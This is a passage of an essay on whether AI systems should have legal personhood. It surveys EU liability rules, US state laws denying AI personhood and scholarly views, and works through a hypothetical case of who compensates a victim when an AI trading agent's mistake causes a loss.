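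EU institutions have since moved away from the idea. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission concluded that liability law did not need to give autonomous systems legal personality. Parliament changed course in October 2020, asking for a new liability regime that would first make clear that AI systems have no legal personality. The AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on the companies and public bodies that supply or use AI. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who sat on the expert group behind the Act's "human-centric" approach, recalled having to keep out "fanciful" language about AI with "subjective experience". Andrej Krištofík, a legal scholar at Masaryk University, reports this recollection in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

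In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to help victims prove fault in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses.

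### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have pre-emptively ruled out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the state code's definition of "person", according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills on AI personhood or consciousness since 2022, but only these four states have passed one.

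Utah's statute is especially broad. It forbids government bodies from granting AI legal personhood or recognising it, and it defines personhood to include the rights and obligations of "a person other than an individual" (Utah Legislature, 2024). This rules out a status like a company's as well as one like a human being's. The statute probably does not stop anyone from forming an ordinary company and letting software run it, because the company would then be the legal person.

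Elsewhere the bills have made less progress. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Bills in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington were pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The newest proposal is from Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat who also wants to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

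The sponsors of the Ohio and Oklahoma bills have very different reasons. Asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Ohio's sponsor answered "imago dei", the idea that humans bear God's image. That answer is plainly anthropocentric, and a posthumanist critique applies to it directly. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", and someone who thinks humans have no special rank could vote for a bill for that reason.

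The Regulatory Review objects that these laws close the question permanently, with no expiry date and no scientific review. A legislature can repeal its own statute, so "permanently" is too strong, but an expiry date would force it to reconsider. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is more vulnerable to this objection than Tennessee's act because, besides denying AI systems personhood, which legislators can decide, it would declare them "nonsentient", which is a factual question they cannot settle by vote.

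Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, call the Ohio bill overbroad, though they agree with its sponsor that a donkey able to speak would still not be human. This comparison does little to support the sponsor's position, because a legal person does not have to be human.

In New Jersey, a bill introduced in October 2026 would instead class chatbots as consumer products and make their providers liable for injuries to users, even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in mid-November (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). It addresses the question Parliament raised in 2017 without creating a new kind of person.

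### A useful device or a recognition of worth

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, separates two kinds of reason for making something a legal person. An instrumental reason is that the status is useful, as it is for companies. An inherent reason is that the entity matters morally. Chesterman thinks neither is yet sufficient for AI. In Chesterman's view, most legal systems could grant AI the status, but none has to and all should refrain for now.

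The instrumental case rests largely on the comparison with companies, which Chesterman rejects because companies are groups of human beings whose decisions can be traced to people. Commerce doesn't need the new status either, because American law already binds people who use software to the contracts it concludes. For accidents, Chesterman prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight and a requirement that operators have money available for possible harms. Chesterman leaves open whether superintelligence, AI that surpasses human beings in every domain, would change the answer.

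Kiršienė, Gruodytė and Amilevičius, three scholars at Kalpokienė's university, had already reached a similar conclusion in *From Computerised Thing to Digital Being* (2020). They examined Parliament's proposal from a technical and a legal point of view, and found that introducing AI personhood at that time would be premature and probably inappropriate. They also thought that existing liability rules might be inadequate for systems that keep learning after their release. AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, which makes the technical finding outdated and the concern about liability more pressing.

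Kurki's bundle theory makes the choice less stark because it treats personhood as a set of separable rights and duties, which lawmakers can consider one at a time. They could let an AI agent hold money and answer for debts without giving it a right to life or a vote. Whether to call the result a "person" is then partly a matter of taste. In Kurki's terms, an agent with only a bank account and some liabilities might be a legal subject but not a person.

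Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish more sharply between fictional and non-fictional personhood, and treat the two as mutually exclusive. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them. It only recognises non-fictional persons, such as human beings, who exist whether or not anyone registers them. International lawyers call this recognition "legal identity", and it brings basic rights such as due process and freedom from slavery.

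Kalpokienė accepts that today's liability and copyright cases may be manageable while AI systems remain legal objects, but worries about later systems and whether the law as a whole will still make sense. People may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, and the law allows neither with an object. This example is weaker than it looks, because a legislature can refuse such marriages without contradicting itself, just as the law already refuses to let people leave their houses to their cats. But if a future system had interests of its own, the comparison with cats would be less reassuring, and a company-like status would protect it poorly, since the law can dissolve a company for convenience.

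A bundle theorist might reply that lawmakers can give an AI system both a company's power to contract and an individual's protection from cruelty. That is possible in principle, but these rules can conflict, for instance when creditors want to wind up an insolvent AI system that the law also protects from deletion.

### Why include AI in particular?

Rejecting human exceptionalism removes one argument for excluding AI systems, that they are not human, but it gives no reason to include them, since rivers, octopuses and washing machines are not human either. Washington's bill, which its sponsor introduced after voters in the city of Everett gave a river legal rights, bans personhood for AI along with atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather. The list is absurd in places, but it groups things much as a thoroughgoing posthumanist would, with everything non-human in one large class.

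A posthumanist who wants AI in particular to have legal standing therefore needs a further reason, and the obvious one is moral worth. According to The Regulatory Review, no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Those figures are a good reason to keep the question open, but they give little support for granting rights to the systems people use now.

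Bobaru would start from relationships instead, asking what responsibilities and vulnerabilities an AI system brings with it. Legal standing would come in degrees. A robotic care assistant could come under labour regulations without being criminally liable, and a conversational AI could be protected against exploitation or deletion "if it displays sentience". But this last condition depends on what the system is like, which is the kind of test the relational approach was meant to replace. Displaying sentience is also a low standard for software that has learned from human writing. Chesterman cites Neil Richards and William Smart, who warn against the "android fallacy" of crediting a machine with moral agency because it behaves socially.

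Krištofík avoids the problem by setting aside AI consciousness and legal personhood and proposing a posthumanist reform that gives machines no rights. The proposal is to reinterpret the AI Act so that human oversight, for example, becomes a continuing task for everyone involved rather than one person approving a system's outputs. This would include transparency duties for developers and monitoring after release. The underlying theory gives equal inherent value to everything that carries information, so it could hardly justify singling out AI anyway.

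Kalpokienė seems closer to Krištofík than to Bobaru on this point. She does not call for rights for AI systems in the abstract of *Teisė, žmonių kūrybiškumas ir generatyvinis dirbtinis intelektas* or in her Alkas.lt interview, and the argument from AI art does not require them.

### Who exactly would hold the status?

Anyone who sues an AI system has to be able to name the defendant, which could be the trained model, one running copy of it, or an agent that a customer has set up with its own instructions and memory. A developer may run thousands of copies at once and replace the model a few months later. Alexander and colleagues would consider only "suitably individuated" systems as persons, and they acknowledge that which systems or instances would qualify is an open question.

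Posthumanist theory makes it harder to treat an AI agent as a separate legal person. Krištofík describes the subject as an "assemblage" of human and non-human parts. If a trading agent, its developer and its user form one assemblage, a court has no obvious reason to single out the agent as the debtor. *Negotiating Personhood Beyond the Human* goes further, using the idea of "fluid personhood" from Guido Sprenger's work on animism to argue against fixed, human-centred categories. Fluid personhood may describe social life well, but a bank that lends money to an agent needs the debtor to remain the same until the loan is repaid.

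One possible way out is to treat AI agents like companies, whose boundaries come from a public register and which nobody thinks of as natural individuals. Alexander and colleagues make a similar point about rivers with legal personality: strictly speaking, the person is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river. A state could register an AI agent with a number and an account, and change the definition whenever it proved inconvenient. A posthumanist could accept this because the boundary is openly artificial.

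But the reason for drawing the boundary would then be practical, and people with no interest in posthumanism could give the same reason. Legal identity is a worse fit, because it presupposes an individual who existed before the law recognised them, and posthumanists doubt that even human beings are such individuals.

Kalpokienė's own proposals suggest that she would tolerate artificial boundaries, since her label for work made without AI depends on one. But that boundary separates kinds of work, and she might think differently about one that separates persons.

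### Who pays when an agent causes a loss

Kaste (2026) reports in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* that some legal scholars think it may soon be necessary to take legal action against the AI itself as well as the company that made it. Bobaru also sees a gap in present law. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators divided responsibility among the safety driver, engineers and supervisors, but the system that had made the driving decisions had no legal status.

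The sociologist Mark Carrigan fears the opposite result. In *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim*, Carrigan repeats an earlier criticism that Braidotti assumes extending legal subjectivity beyond humans is inherently progressive. Carrigan warns that if factory robots were legal subjects, their owners could use that status to shield themselves from legal challenges over mass redundancies. The criticism is directed at Braidotti, not Kalpokienė. Carrigan also points to Character.AI, a chatbot company that has claimed free speech protection for its chatbots' output, but says only that posthumanists helped to create a climate in which such claims seem plausible. Even that influence is hard to show, since a company's lawyers can make a free speech argument without drawing on posthumanism.

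A hypothetical case shows when each side is right. A trading firm uses an AI agent to arrange freight, and the agent makes a mistake that costs a customer, Jonas, €100,000. In this example, the law lets the agent hold its own money, and it has €20,000.

If only the firm is liable and it can pay, Jonas recovers the full €100,000. If only the agent is liable, he recovers €20,000 and bears the other €80,000 himself. If both are liable for the whole loss, he recovers €100,000, with €20,000 from the agent and €80,000 from the firm.

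The results change if the firm is bankrupt and pays its creditors ten cents in the euro. They also change if the firm is liable only for carelessness and was not careless, while the agent is liable regardless of fault.

| Who can be liable | Firm is liable and can pay | Firm is liable but bankrupt | Firm was not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm only | €100,000 | €10,000 | €0 |
| Agent only | €20,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
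| Both | €100,000 | €28,000 | €20,000 |

If the firm is bankrupt and both it and the agent are liable, Jonas gets the agent's €20,000 first and then a tenth of the remaining €80,000. The agent's money helps him because the firm's other creditors cannot claim it.

Jonas is therefore never worse off when the agent is liable in addition to the firm, and sometimes the agent's liability fills a gap left by the firm's. But if the agent is liable instead of the firm, he ordinarily loses €80,000. Carrigan's warning is right about that substitution, and Chesterman makes the same point when he calls damages from a machine that owns nothing "an empty formality".

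Substitution also weakens the firm's reasons to be careful. Suppose a €30,000 safety check would have prevented the mistake. A firm facing a €100,000 bill would pay for the check, but a firm that stands to lose only the €20,000 it put in the agent's account would not. The firm would also choose how much to put in the account, which would cap what its victims could recover.

A defender of electronic personhood could reply that firms can already do this. The trading firm could set up a subsidiary with €20,000, have it run the agent, and leave Jonas to sue the subsidiary. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger is unique to AI, but a weak argument for the new status. Courts have long experience deciding when to disregard a sham company and make its owners pay, and they would have to develop such rules for agents from scratch.

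Compulsory insurance would protect Jonas better than any option in the table. If the law made the firm liable regardless of fault and required it to insure for at least €100,000, he would recover everything in all three situations, and the agent would need no legal status. Parliament listed compulsory insurance among its options in 2017. Even a separate fund does not require personhood. Roman slaves were not legal persons but could trade with a fund called a *peculium*, which some writers on AI, including Ugo Pagallo, have taken as a model. Insurance works least well when nobody can identify the agent's operator, because nobody would have bought a policy. The victim might then be able to recover only from money held in the agent's name, if somebody had put it there.

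Kalpokienė's remarks on technology policy suggest that she would share Carrigan's concern. Her call for accountability and her warning about "ethics washing" both count against a legal status that would let a firm make its victims seek compensation from an AI agent with almost no money. This is only an inference, because neither remark is about AI personhood. Even if she shares the concern, she could still accept holding an agent liable in addition to its operator.
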